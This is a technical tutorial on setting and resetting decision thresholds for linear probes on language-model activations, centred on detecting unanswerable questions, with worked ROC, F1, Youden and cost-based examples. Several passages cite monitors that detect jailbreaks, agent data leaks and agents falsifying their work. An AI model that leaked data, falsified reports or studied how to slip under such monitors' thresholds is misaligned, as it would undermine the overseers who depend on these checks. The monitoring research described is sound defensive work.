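# Setting and resetting the decision threshold of an activation-based classifier on a new dataset

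## How activations become a yes-or-no decision

An activation-based classifier, or probe, is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes while processing a text. It reduces those numbers to one score and, if the score is above a threshold, flags the text, for example as a harmful prompt or as a question that the model should decline to answer. A threshold chosen on one dataset can work badly on another. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) built such a classifier to find questions that cannot be answered from a given passage. With a threshold chosen on SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, it wrongly flagged 15% of the answerable questions in that dataset. With the same threshold, it wrongly flagged 84% of the answerable questions in MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions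 require facts from several paragraphs, even though unanswerable questions there still tended to score higher than answerable ones.

The source dataset is the one used to set the threshold, and the target dataset is the new one the classifier is applied to. A frozen threshold is a source threshold used unchanged on the target. Recalibration means choosing a new threshold for the target while keeping the rest of the classifier the same.

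### Questions that a passage cannot answer

A question counts as unanswerable here if the passage that comes with it lacks the information needed to answer it, even if the answer can be found elsewhere. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018), which introduced SQuAD 2.0, gives an example from an article on the Endangered Species Act. The passage mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. "What did the 1937 treaty prohibit?" would be answerable, but "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" is not, because the passage never names it. A careless reader might still answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act". The crowdworkers who wrote the dataset's 53,775 unanswerable questions had to make sure that the passage contained a wrong answer of the right type. These decoys made up roughly half of the wrong answers that systems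 and people gave to unanswerable questions.

Language models also answer such unanswerable questions, and how often they do so depends heavily on the prompt. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, tested the model Flan-UL2 on questions that people had typed into Google. Its F1 score for identifying unanswerable questions (explained below; the maximum is 100) was 13.8 with a plain prompt and 83.9 with a prompt that mentioned the possibility of not answering. They also found that a simple classifier could recover answerability from the model's activations without that hint.

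### Activations and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes an activation for each token, which is a vector of several thousand numbers. Each activation can depend on all the text before it, so the activation at the end of a prompt can carry information about both the passage and the question.

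Nobody assigned meanings to these numbers. But researchers have often found that a property of the text corresponds to a direction among them, so that activations lie further along the direction when the text has the property. The general idea is the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* states it as a sum: *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the activation *h* as c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept that the model represents. To project *h* onto a direction is to take its dot product with a vector v̂ of length one, and the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products:

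h·v̂ = c₁·v̂ + c₂·v̂ + … + cₙ·v̂

The projection measures only unanswerability if the vector for unanswerability points along v̂ and the vectors for all other concepts are perpendicular to v̂. If another concept's vector is not quite perpendicular, its component along v̂ also contributes to the score.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites counterexamples to the strong version of the hypothesis, which holds that every feature is a direction. Some models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, which holds that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute. The survey concludes that a claim that features are directions is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. The choice of feature can matter a lot. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear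 probes for black against white stones were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" were 99% accurate.

There is decent evidence that answerable and unanswerable questions can be linearly separated in a model's activations. Slobodkin and colleagues found such a separation in three models. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, report that a single direction separates answerable questions from structurally unanswerable ones, such as the cotangent of −540°, in models from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. However, a probe may be detecting something simpler than answerability. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports controls in which surface features of the question also recover the signal, and it narrows its claims accordingly. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), the probe beat a word-frequency classifier by a wide margin on mathematical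 questions and on questions about passages, but vocabulary alone could separate the classes in datasets of questions with no known answer.

### From class means to a score

Lavi and colleagues released their method in September 2025 and published it at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026. The method starts with 1,200 training examples per dataset, half of them unanswerable. Each prompt contains a passage, a question and an instruction to reply "unanswerable" if the passage does not answer the question. The researchers ran the prompts through two open-weight chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT, and collected activations at the few formatting tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. The model has processed the whole message by the time it reaches these tokens.

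For each layer and each of these positions they average the activations of the unanswerable examples, do the same for the answerable ones, and subtract:

v = (mean activation, unanswerable) − (mean activation, answerable)

That gives one candidate direction per combination of layer and position. To choose among the candidates, Lavi and colleagues look for the one that does most to make the model abstain. On separate validation examples they add the candidate vector to the activation at its own layer and position, let the model carry on computing, and record the probability *p* that the next token is "un", with which both models begin the word "unanswerable". The candidate's steering score is the average over the validation examples of

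log p − log(1 − p)

which is the log-odds of abstaining. A probability of 50% gives 0 and a probability of 90% gives about 2.2. The candidate with the highest average wins. For Llama the winner came from layer 16 of 32 on every dataset, and for Gemma from layer 26 or 27 of 48.

Probes usually work best on activations from the middle layers. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports this pattern for probes that classify statements as true or false. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2025) found that activations taken before the first word of an answer predict whether the answer will be correct, and that predictive power levels off in intermediate layers. Lee and colleagues describe why the middle layers work best as an open problem, since the theory of linear directions mostly concerns the last layer.

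Lavi and colleagues then divide the winning vector by its length to get v̂. They score a new input by projecting its activation h, taken at the chosen layer and position, onto v̂ (h·v̂). Dividing by the length doesn't change the ranking of inputs, but it sets the scale so that, on the training examples, the average unanswerable score exceeds the average answerable score by exactly the length of the original vector. The score has no natural zero or upper limit, so a raw value such as 3 can't be classified without a threshold. Lavi and colleagues choose the threshold using the validation set and classify every input that scores above it as unanswerable.

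Selection by steering is meant to find a direction that the model uses, which is a stronger property than being readable from the activations. When Lavi and colleagues pushed activations strongly along the selected direction, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. A strong push the other way reduced abstention to 19.4% and 2.0%, respectively. This is good evidence that the direction controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents answerability, because a direction that only meant "say unanswerable" would have the same effect. Only the classification results can show whether the score sorts questions correctly.

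Independent evidence supports steering with class means. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes a test on 4,000 trivia questions. Among questions that the models got wrong with high uncertainty, adding a class-mean difference raised abstention by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models respectively. Adding a random direction raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. A trained probe's direction worked about as well as the class-mean difference in Qwen and Gemma, but in LLaMA it raised abstention by only 32 points. So the best direction for detecting a property is not necessarily the best one for changing behaviour.

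### The logistic-regression probe

The more common way to build such a classifier is logistic regression. Slobodkin and colleagues trained theirs on 800 examples per dataset, half answerable and half not, using the last layer's activation at the first token the model generated. Training produces a weight vector *w* and an intercept *b*, and the probe outputs

p = σ(w·h + b)

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The usual rule flags the input when *p* exceeds 0.5. Since σ(0) = 0.5, this amounts to flagging when w·h > −b. The weight vector is a direction, w·h is a score, and −b is a threshold that training has already chosen. Someone who downloads a trained probe and runs it on new data is applying a frozen threshold, whether or not they think of it that way.

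With standardisation, part of the threshold also sits in the scaler. *Knowing When Not to Answer* takes the activation at the last token of the prompt, and its scaler subtracts each coordinate's training mean *m* and divides by its training standard deviation *s*. In terms of the unscaled activation *h*, the rule is to flag when (w/s)·h > (w/s)·m − b. The threshold therefore includes the source dataset's average activation. The paper freezes both the probe and the scaler when testing on other datasets, so the source average stays in the threshold.

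Logistic regression and the difference of class means can produce different directions from the same data. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why with a hypothetical case. Suppose that truth lies along one direction in the activations, and that an unrelated feature varies independently of truth along another direction that isn't perpendicular to the first. The feature averages out of the difference between the class means, which therefore points along truth. Logistic regression tilts its direction away from the feature because this separates the training examples by a wider margin. A tilt is useful on new data from the same distribution, and Marks and Tegmark add one to the class-mean probe by multiplying its direction by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which makes the method linear discriminant analysis. On data from elsewhere, the unrelated feature may behave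 differently, and the tilt could just as well make the classifier worse.

However the direction is found, the threshold defines a hyperplane, a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes such a boundary for truth. Changing the threshold moves the boundary along the direction without rotating it, so recalibration can correct the boundary's position but not its angle.

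### Counting right and wrong decisions

On SQuAD 2.0, with Llama and a threshold from the same dataset, Lavi and colleagues' classifier recognised 80.3% of unanswerable and 85.2% of answerable questions. Rounded to 100 questions of each kind, with unanswerable as the positive class (the one to flag), that makes:

| | Flagged as unanswerable | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
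| Answerable questions | 15 (false positives) | 85 (true negatives) | 100 |

Recall is the share of a class that the classifier assigns correctly. It is computed along the rows and is 80% for unanswerable questions and 85% for answerable ones. Recall on the positive class is also called the true-positive rate. The false-positive rate is the share of answerable questions that the classifier flags, which is 15%, or one minus the answerable recall. Precision is the share of the questions assigned to a class that belong to it, and it is computed down the columns. Of the 95 flagged questions, 80 are unanswerable, a precision of 84.2%. Of the 105 unflagged questions, 85 are answerable, a precision of 81.0%. Precision depends on the class mix, the share of examples that are unanswerable. If there were only 10 unanswerable questions instead of 100 and both recalls stayed the same, the classifier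 would flag 8 of them and the same 15 answerable ones, and precision on flagged questions would drop to 35%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*, 2PR/(P + R), which stays low if either is low. In the table it is 82.1% for the unanswerable class and 82.9% for the answerable class. The macro-average F1 is the mean of the two, 82.5%. Reporting it helps because F1 on one class can make a useless classifier look partly successful. A classifier that flags all 200 questions as unanswerable has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50% on the unanswerable class, so its F1 on that class is 66.7%. Its F1 on the answerable class is zero, so its macro-average is only 33.3%. When source and target were the same dataset, Lavi and colleagues' direction had a mean macro-average F1 of 83.7% for Llama and 82.4% for Gemma, and the logistic probe did better, at 86.5% and 87.8%. On unseen datasets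 the direction usually scored higher than the probe.

All these figures were calculated as if the labels were correct, but some labels are wrong. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 questions labeled unanswerable in SQuAD 2.0 and found that 7% had an answer. Lavi and colleagues examined 100 of their classifier's errors on two datasets and attributed 26 to incorrect labels. Small differences in F1 may therefore be unreliable.

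### Ranking and the threshold

Each threshold gives one pair of true-positive and false-positive rates, called its operating point. In the table, the true-positive rate is 80% and the false-positive rate is 15%. Lowering the threshold flags more answerable and unanswerable questions alike, so neither rate can fall, and raising it has the opposite effect. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the operating points for all thresholds, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true-positive rate on the vertical. A perfect classifier would reach the top left corner, where it flags every unanswerable question and no answerable one. The table's point is √(0.15² + 0.20²) = 0.25 from that corner. Lavi and colleagues choose the threshold that minimizes this distance on the validation set.

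The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) summarises the classifier's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random unanswerable question scores above a random answerable one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. Because AUROC doesn't depend on any particular threshold, it can stay high even when the threshold in use produces many wrong decisions.

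For example, a classifier might give three answerable questions scores of 1, 2 and 4, and three unanswerable ones scores of 3, 5 and 6. Of the nine pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the unanswerable question scores higher in eight (the exception is 3 against 4), so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A threshold of 2.5 catches all three unanswerable questions and wrongly flags one answerable question. Adding 3 to every score doesn't change the AUROC, but the threshold of 2.5 now flags all six questions, because the lowest score is 4. Raising the threshold to 5.5 restores the original decisions.

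The same holds for any constant *k*, because x + k > y + k exactly when x > y. The ROC curve doesn't change, but a fixed threshold now corresponds to a different point on it. Such a shift can arise when every text in the target dataset shares some feature that the source lacked. If that feature adds the same vector *d* to every activation, every score changes by d·v̂. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which evaluates detectors of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), accordingly reports ranking quality separately from the detection rate at a fixed threshold.

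### Two meanings of calibration

Threshold calibration means choosing the cut-off on a score so that the resulting decisions have acceptable error rates. Probability calibration concerns whether a classifier's probabilities match how often it is right, so that predictions given a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups examples by stated probability and averages the gap between each group's average stated probability and its actual share of positives, weighted by group size.

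A classifier can separate two classes perfectly even if its probabilities are poorly calibrated. For example, a classifier that estimates the probability that a question is unanswerable might give 0.9 to every unanswerable question and 0.6 to every answerable one. A threshold of 0.75 makes no mistakes, but none of the questions given 0.6 are unanswerable, when 60% of them should be. Calibrated probabilities don't guarantee a useful threshold either. If a classifier gives 0.5 to every question in a balanced dataset, its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate the two classes.

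To turn raw scores into probabilities, researchers mostly use Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to labelled examples, or isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) applies both to probes that predict whether a model answers medical questions correctly, fitting them on one half of the held-out data and measuring expected calibration error (ECE) on the other. A rising Platt curve preserves the ranking of the scores, and each probability cut-off on it corresponds to one threshold on the raw score. Refitting the curve on the target dataset and cutting at 50% therefore also resets the threshold, but moving the threshold alone doesn't change the probabilities.

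Probabilities transfer to new datasets no better than thresholds do. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), a Platt-scaled probe for compliance had an expected calibration error of 0.023 in the domain it was fitted on and 0.156 across domains, with a 95th percentile of 0.40. A rule like "flag above 50%" still depends on the source data, because the curve that converts scores to probabilities was fitted to that data.

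## Choosing a threshold on the source dataset

A logistic-regression probe has a default threshold of 0.5 probability, which is most likely not optimal for a given task, according to *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for the Python library scikit-learn. A class-mean direction has no default threshold.

A researcher can choose a threshold by scoring a set of labelled examples, trying every cut-off between neighbouring scores, and keeping the one that does best on some criterion. The classifier must not have trained on these examples. A probe usually separates its training examples more cleanly than new ones, so a threshold set on the training examples will make more mistakes on new ones. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which tests a probe for detecting leaks by AI agents, reports that a threshold set on the training episodes does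 not transfer. Lavi and colleagues set their threshold on 800 validation examples, 400 of each class, and report results on 2,000 others.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) uses a stricter method for a probe that screens prompts to Google's Gemini for cyberattacks. The validation and test data come from different distributions, so the test results can't benefit from a threshold tuned to the same kind of data. The validation set contains only short prompts, while the test sets also contain long prompts, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks.

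### What moving the threshold trades

Suppose that answerable questions have normally distributed scores with mean 0, that unanswerable questions have normally distributed scores with mean 2, that both standard deviations are 1, and that the two classes are the same size. At threshold *t*, with Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

true-positive rate = Φ(2 − t)  and  false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(t)

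The AUROC is 0.921. The decisions vary a lot with the threshold (all figures are percentages):

| Threshold | Unanswerable recall | Unanswerable precision | Answerable recall | Answerable precision | Macro-average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7 | 66.2 | 50.0 | 95.6 | 72.3 |
| 1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 1.645 (5% false positives) | 63.9 | 92.7 | 95.0 | 72.5 | 78.9 |
| 2.326 (1% false positives) | 37.2 | 97.4 | 99.0 | 61.2 | 64.7 |

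Raising the threshold makes flags more reliable, but it also makes the classifier miss more unanswerable questions. At a threshold of 2.326, 97.4% of the flagged questions are unanswerable, but so are nearly 40% of the questions it doesn't flag.

As the threshold rises, each false alarm avoided also brings more extra misses. Per 100 questions of each class, moving from 1 to 1.645 prevents about 11 false alarms and causes about 20 extra misses, or 1.9 misses per false alarm avoided. Moving from 1.645 to 2.326 prevents only 4 more false alarms and causes about 27 more misses, or 6.7 per false alarm avoided. The highest answerable scores lie in the middle of the unanswerable ones, so a threshold above them misses many of the unanswerable questions it is meant to catch.

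### The ROC corner and Youden's index

With TPR and FPR for the true-positive and false-positive rates, Lavi and colleagues' corner rule minimizes the squared distance

(1 − TPR)² + FPR²

Youden's index is the main alternative, and is simply

J = TPR − FPR

The rule is to pick the threshold with the highest J. *Index for rating diagnostic tests* (Youden, 1950) proposed J for comparing medical tests, and researchers later also used it to choose thresholds. Since 1 − J = (1 − TPR) + FPR, maximizing J minimizes the sum of the two error rates. The corner rule minimizes the sum of their squares, so it penalizes one large error rate more than two moderate ones with the same sum.

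Youden's index (J) can be the same for a lopsided classifier and a balanced one. *Binary diagnostic tests*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, describes two tests with J = 0.6. One correctly identifies 90% of positives and 70% of negatives, and the other 70% of positives and 90% of negatives. A test that correctly identifies 80% of each also has J = 0.6. The corner rule selects this balanced test because it lies 0.28 from the corner, while the lopsided tests lie 0.32 from it.

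Calculus shows when the two rules choose the same threshold. Write f₁(t) and f₀(t) for the densities of unanswerable and answerable scores at *t*. Raising the threshold slightly adds misses in proportion to f₁(t) and removes false alarms in proportion to f₀(t). The sum of the error rates is lowest where these balance:

f₁(t) = f₀(t)

For the sum of squares, each density gets multiplied by the error rate it affects:

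(1 − TPR) · f₁(t) = FPR · f₀(t)

Both equations hold at the same threshold only if the two error rates are equal where the densities cross. In the example above, the densities cross at 1, halfway between the means, and both error rates there are 15.9%.

The two error rates generally aren't equal if one class is more spread out than the other. If the means stay at 0 and 2 but the unanswerable scores have a standard deviation of 2, Youden's index picks a threshold of 1.24, which catches 64.8% of unanswerable questions and wrongly flags 10.8% of answerable ones. The corner rule reduces the large miss rate by lowering the threshold to 0.89, which catches 71.0% and wrongly flags 18.6%. This splits the errors more evenly between the classes, but raises the total from 45.9 to 47.6 per 100 questions of each class.

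The gap can be bigger on real data. *Using ROC Curves to Choose Minimally Important Change Thresholds* compares rules for deciding how large a change in a patient's disability score must be to count as important. In data from a British trial of treatments for back pain, the corner rule gave a cut-off of 5 points and the rule equivalent to Youden's index gave 3. According to the corrected table in *Correction* (2015), the 5-point cut-off correctly classified 65.6% of positives and 78.1% of negatives, while the 3-point cut-off correctly classified 87.5% and 59.0%. The corner rule's result was also fragile, since the squared distance was 0.166 at 5 points and 0.169 at 4.

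Youden's index is easier to interpret because it minimises the sum of the two error rates, which is twice the share of examples the classifier gets wrong when the classes are equal in size. The squared distance to the corner doesn't count anything a user would care about. But the corner rule may be less sensitive to noise. *Optimal cut-point definition in biomarkers* simulated medical data in which follow-up ended before some patients had the outcome of interest. In one setting with 50 observations, the mean squared error of the estimated threshold was 0.203 for Youden's index and 0.079 for the corner rule. In another setting with 400 observations, the errors were 0.120 and 0.021.

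The two-normal example suggests a reason. Moving the threshold from 1 to 0.8 raises the sum of the error rates by only 3%, but it raises the sum of their squares by 15%. Youden's index has a flatter optimum, so chance can move the chosen threshold further. These simulations used censored survival times, so they are only indirect evidence about probe scores, but the same argument should apply to any small validation set.

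Maximizing Youden's index (J) also involves an assumption about how bad each kind of error is. Youden wrote that the index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives", but *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that this is true only if the classes are the same size. If a quarter of the examples are positive, maximizing J treats one false negative as being as bad as three false positives. Lavi and colleagues' validation sets are balanced, so Youden's statement would hold for them.

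### The highest F1

Another common rule is to maximize F1 on the positive class. Counting true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), F1 can be written as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

True negatives don't appear. The classifier gets no credit for leaving an answerable question alone, except insofar as it avoids a false positive.

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows that if a classifier's probabilities are calibrated, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half of the best achievable F1. F1 is twice the number of true positives, divided by the sum of the number of flagged examples and the number of actual positives. Flagging one more example, with probability *p* of being positive, adds 2*p* to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator. This raises the ratio only if 2*p* is greater than the current F1, so the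 classifier should keep flagging until *p* falls to F1/2.

Since F1 can't exceed 1, the probability at this threshold can't exceed 0.5. In the two-normal example, the highest F1 on unanswerable questions is 84.4%, at a score of 0.84, where the probability that a question is unanswerable is 42.2%. The classifier then catches 87.6% of unanswerable questions and wrongly flags 20.0% of answerable ones. If answerable questions were the positive class instead, the best threshold would be 1.16, even though the questions and their scores are the same.

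F1 also rewards indiscriminate flagging. Lipton and colleagues prove that if a classifier is completely uninformative, giving every example the same score, the way to maximize expected F1 is to flag everything. If a share *b* of the examples is positive, the resulting score is

F1 = 2b / (1 + b)

On a balanced dataset, a classifier can get an F1 of 66.7% by labelling every question positive without reading it, so an F1 of 70% is barely above that.

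The threshold that Lavi and colleagues chose on SQuAD 2.0 produced a case like this on MuSiQue, where it flagged most of the answerable questions. With Llama, F1 was 69.6% on unanswerable questions, only 2.9 points above the baseline, and 27.7% on answerable questions, for a macro-average of 48.7%. A threshold chosen by macro-average F1 doesn't depend on which class is called positive, and in the two-normal example it is 1.

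The best F1 threshold depends on the other examples in the dataset, which is a problem if the threshold has to work on a different dataset. Lipton and colleagues describe an example with a 10% probability of being positive. If that is the highest probability in its batch, the F1 rule flags the example. If all the other examples in a large batch have a probability of 50%, the best F1 is close to two thirds, so the threshold is about one third and the rule does not flag the same example. They warn of a similar problem in assigning 26,853 subject labels to medical articles. If the useful features for a rare label have been lost, optimizing the average F1 over labels leads the system to assign that label frequently.

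### A fixed false-positive rate

Monitors for harmful prompts and agent behaviour usually can't weight false positives and false negatives equally, because most of their inputs are harmless and someone may have to review each alarm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) therefore assumes that whoever deploys a monitor has a fixed limit on false positives, and looks for the threshold that detects the most misuse within that limit.

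The calculation needs only negative examples. For a permitted false-positive rate α, the threshold is the (1 − α) quantile of their scores. For α = 5%, a researcher sorts the scores of the negative validation examples and puts the threshold just below the top 5%. A lower threshold would exceed the permitted rate, and a higher one could not catch more positives. If the negative scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the threshold is 1.645 for α = 5%, as in the table above, and 2.326 for α = 1%. *Pre-Crime for Agents* uses this method, setting the threshold so that it flags 5% of an agent's benign control calls.

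The rule needs no positive examples, which helps when misuse is rare or hard to collect. But it sets the threshold without regard to how many positives the classifier misses. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests a probe that detects falsification by AI agents, using activations from the model GLM-4.7-Flash as it reprocesses recorded runs of Gemini agents. The probe's AUROC is 0.979. It detects 56.8% of the runs with falsification at a threshold that flags 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flags 1%. The two-normal classifier has a lower AUROC, 0.921, but would detect 37.2% of positives at a false-positive rate of 1%.

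If the probe's scores had followed two normal distributions with equal spreads and an AUROC of 0.979, it would have caught about 71% of positives at a 1% false positive rate. The comparison is rough, since *AgentDecept* counts false positives by turn and detections by run, but it suggests that a few harmless turns score very high. AUROC averages over all pairs of positives and negatives, so a few high-scoring negatives hardly affect it, but they determine how high a strict threshold must be.

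A strict threshold also depends on very few examples. In a validation set with 400 answerable questions, such as Lavi and colleagues', a budget of 1% allows four false positives, so the four or five highest scores among answerable questions determine the threshold. A few mislabelled questions among them could change it substantially. Guaranteeing that the true false-positive rate stays within the budget requires a larger sample or a safety margin.

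A threshold's false-positive rate also depends on whether it is measured over calls or episodes. In *Pre-Crime for Agents*, flags cluster within episodes, so the share of flagged calls doesn't show how many episodes contain a false alarm. The number of episodes matters more if a flag halts the agent. A stricter threshold, set using the episode-level rate, flags only 0.1% of calls in episodes where the agent refuses to leak, but it catches just 26% of leaking episodes by their first leak.

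### The lowest expected cost

All of these rules make some assumption about how bad each error is. It is also possible to state the costs outright. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the standard approach: for each example, choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. Suppose that a false positive costs C_FP, a false negative costs C_FN, and correct decisions cost nothing. If a question has probability *p* of being unanswerable, flagging it costs (1 − p)·C_FP on average and not flagging it costs p·C_FN. Flagging is at least as good when

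p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.1, and the classifier should flag many questions that are probably answerable. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

This formula works only if the probabilities are accurate. For classifiers that rank examples well but give probabilities much too close to 0 or 1, Elkan recommends finding the threshold empirically. The same approach works for a class-mean direction, which doesn't produce probabilities. The researcher adds up the cost of the mistakes on the validation set at each candidate threshold and picks the one with the lowest total.

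In terms of densities, the National Academies' *Appendix D* gives the condition for the best threshold on a raw score. With *b* for the share of positives, it is

b · C_FN · f₁(t) = (1 − b) · C_FP · f₀(t)

With equal classes and equal costs, this is the same condition as for Youden's index. In the two-normal example f₁(t)/f₀(t) = e^(2t − 2), so the solution is

t = 1 + ½ ln(C_FP / C_FN)

If a false alarm counts five times as much as a miss, the threshold rises from 1 to 1.80. Counting each miss as 1, this change lowers the weighted total of errors per 100 questions of each class from 95 to 60. If a miss instead counts five times as much as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.20. The classifier then catches 96.4% of unanswerable questions and refuses 42.3% of answerable ones.

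Under the same equation, a 5% limit on the false-positive rate is optimal in this example if a false alarm is about 3.6 times as bad as a miss, and a 1% limit is optimal if it is about 14 times as bad. Someone who chooses 1% because it is a round number is therefore implicitly treating a false alarm as about 14 times as bad as a miss. If they find that ratio absurd, they should pick a different limit, unless the limit comes from the number of alarms that reviewers can handle.

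Kramár and colleagues use a version of the cost rule for Gemini. They choose the threshold that minimizes a weighted combination of false-positive and false-negative rates on the validation set, with the largest weight on false positives for harmless prompts unrelated to cybersecurity. This weighting makes sense for a probe that reads all incoming traffic, because even a small false-positive rate affects many ordinary users.

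Kramár and colleagues also test a cascade, which uses two thresholds instead of one. The probe clears everything below the lower threshold and flags everything above the upper one, and a more expensive language model decides the cases in between. In the two-normal example, thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5 would send 24% of the questions to the language model. The probe would be wrong on 8.8% of the rest, compared with 15.9% of all questions under a single threshold of 1. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower test error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

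### Matching the rule to the use

Researchers need a threshold when somebody has to act on the classifier's result or when a benchmark requires decisions. If they only want to know whether a direction contains a signal, they can use the area under the ROC curve, which Smits recommends instead of a threshold for medical tests in early development.

For a benchmark with balanced classes and no particular application, Youden's index is the easiest to justify because it minimizes total errors. The corner rule is a reasonable substitute if the validation set is small or if a very uneven split between the classes would be a problem. Lavi and colleagues' choice fits their purpose. When source and target are the same dataset, their two recalls for Llama differ by at most five percentage points. F1 on one class makes more sense for tasks like document search, where correctly ignoring an irrelevant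 document has no value. It is a poor fit for answerability because a system that refuses answerable questions is not much use.

If a monitor has a limited number of reviewers, its threshold should be set to give a fixed false-positive rate, provided that its developers also report how much it catches at that rate. If the damage from each error is at least roughly known, minimizing expected cost is better. Smits notes that even a qualitative judgment about which error is worse can guide the choice. For a medical assistant that answers from a patient's records, an invented answer is probably worse than a needless refusal, so the threshold should be lower than the balanced rules would give.

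Sometimes one threshold doesn't suit every user. *ScopeJudge* (2026) evaluates language models that check the actions of hacking agents before they run. A miss lets the agent carry out an unauthorised action, while a false alarm sends a legitimate action to a human. Too many false alarms may tire the human into approving everything. *ScopeJudge* therefore recommends two operating points instead of the one with the highest F1. One keeps recall high at low running cost, and the other raises recall as far as possible before precision falls sharply.

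## Finding out what changed on the target dataset

A frozen threshold can fail for different reasons, which need different fixes. If every score on the target dataset has risen by the same amount, raising the threshold by that amount restores the original decisions. If answerable and unanswerable questions now get similar scores, every threshold makes many mistakes, and the classifier needs a different direction. The error rates at the frozen threshold can be almost identical in the two cases, so they don't show whether resetting the threshold will help.

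### Shifts, stretches and overlap

In the two-normal example, answerable scores have mean 0 and unanswerable scores have mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A threshold of 1 gives a recall of 84.1% on each class.

Suppose that both classes score 1 higher on the target dataset. The answerable mean is then exactly at the threshold, so the classifier flags half of the answerable questions. The unanswerable mean is two standard deviations above the threshold, so unanswerable recall rises to Φ(2) = 97.7%. With equal classes, precision on flagged questions drops from 84.1% to 97.7/(97.7 + 50) = 66.2%. If both classes score 1 lower instead, the classifier catches only half of the unanswerable questions, and answerable recall rises to 97.7%. The AUROC stays at 0.921 in both cases because the shift doesn't change the order of the scores.

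A shift only moves the operating point along the source dataset's ROC curve, so if the target operating point is clearly below that curve, something else has changed. This check is weak near the top right corner, where all ROC curves meet.

A change in the spread of the scores can damage the ranking, but doesn't always. If every score doubles, the means become 0 and 4 and the standard deviations become 2. Doubling preserves order, so the AUROC stays the same and a threshold of 2 restores the original decisions. But if each class spreads out around its own mean while the means stay at 0 and 2, the classes overlap more. With standard deviations of 2, the original threshold of 1 is half a standard deviation from each mean, so recall is Φ(0.5) = 69.1% on each class, and the AUROC falls to 0.760. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because it is already halfway between the means.

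The classes also overlap more if their means move closer together. If the unanswerable mean drops from 2 to 1 and the standard deviations stay at 1, the AUROC is again 0.760. The frozen threshold now misses half of the unanswerable questions. Recalibrating to the best threshold, 0.5, raises the average of the two recalls only from 67.1% to 69.1%.

In the worst case, the classes swap order. If answerable questions have a mean score of 2 and unanswerable ones a mean score of 0, the AUROC is 0.079. Any threshold then flags a larger share of the answerable questions than of the unanswerable ones, so no threshold beats flagging everything or flagging nothing.

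| Change on the target | Unanswerable recall at 1 (%) | Answerable recall at 1 (%) | AUROC | Best threshold | Recall on each class there (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 84.1 | 0.921 | 1 | 84.1 |
| Both classes rise by 1 | 97.7 | 50.0 | 0.921 | 2 | 84.1 |
| Both classes fall by 1 | 50.0 | 97.7 | 0.921 | 0 | 84.1 |
| Every score doubles | 93.3 | 69.1 | 0.921 | 2 | 84.1 |
| Both spreads double, means stay | 69.1 | 69.1 | 0.760 | 1 | 69.1 |
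| Unanswerable mean falls to 1 | 50.0 | 84.1 | 0.760 | 0.5 | 69.1 |
| Classes swap places | 15.9 | 15.9 | 0.079 | none | – |

These changes can occur together. If the answerable mean moves by *a*, the unanswerable mean moves by *b*, and both standard deviations become *s*, then

best threshold = 1 + (a + b)/2

AUROC = Φ((2 + b − a) / (s√2))

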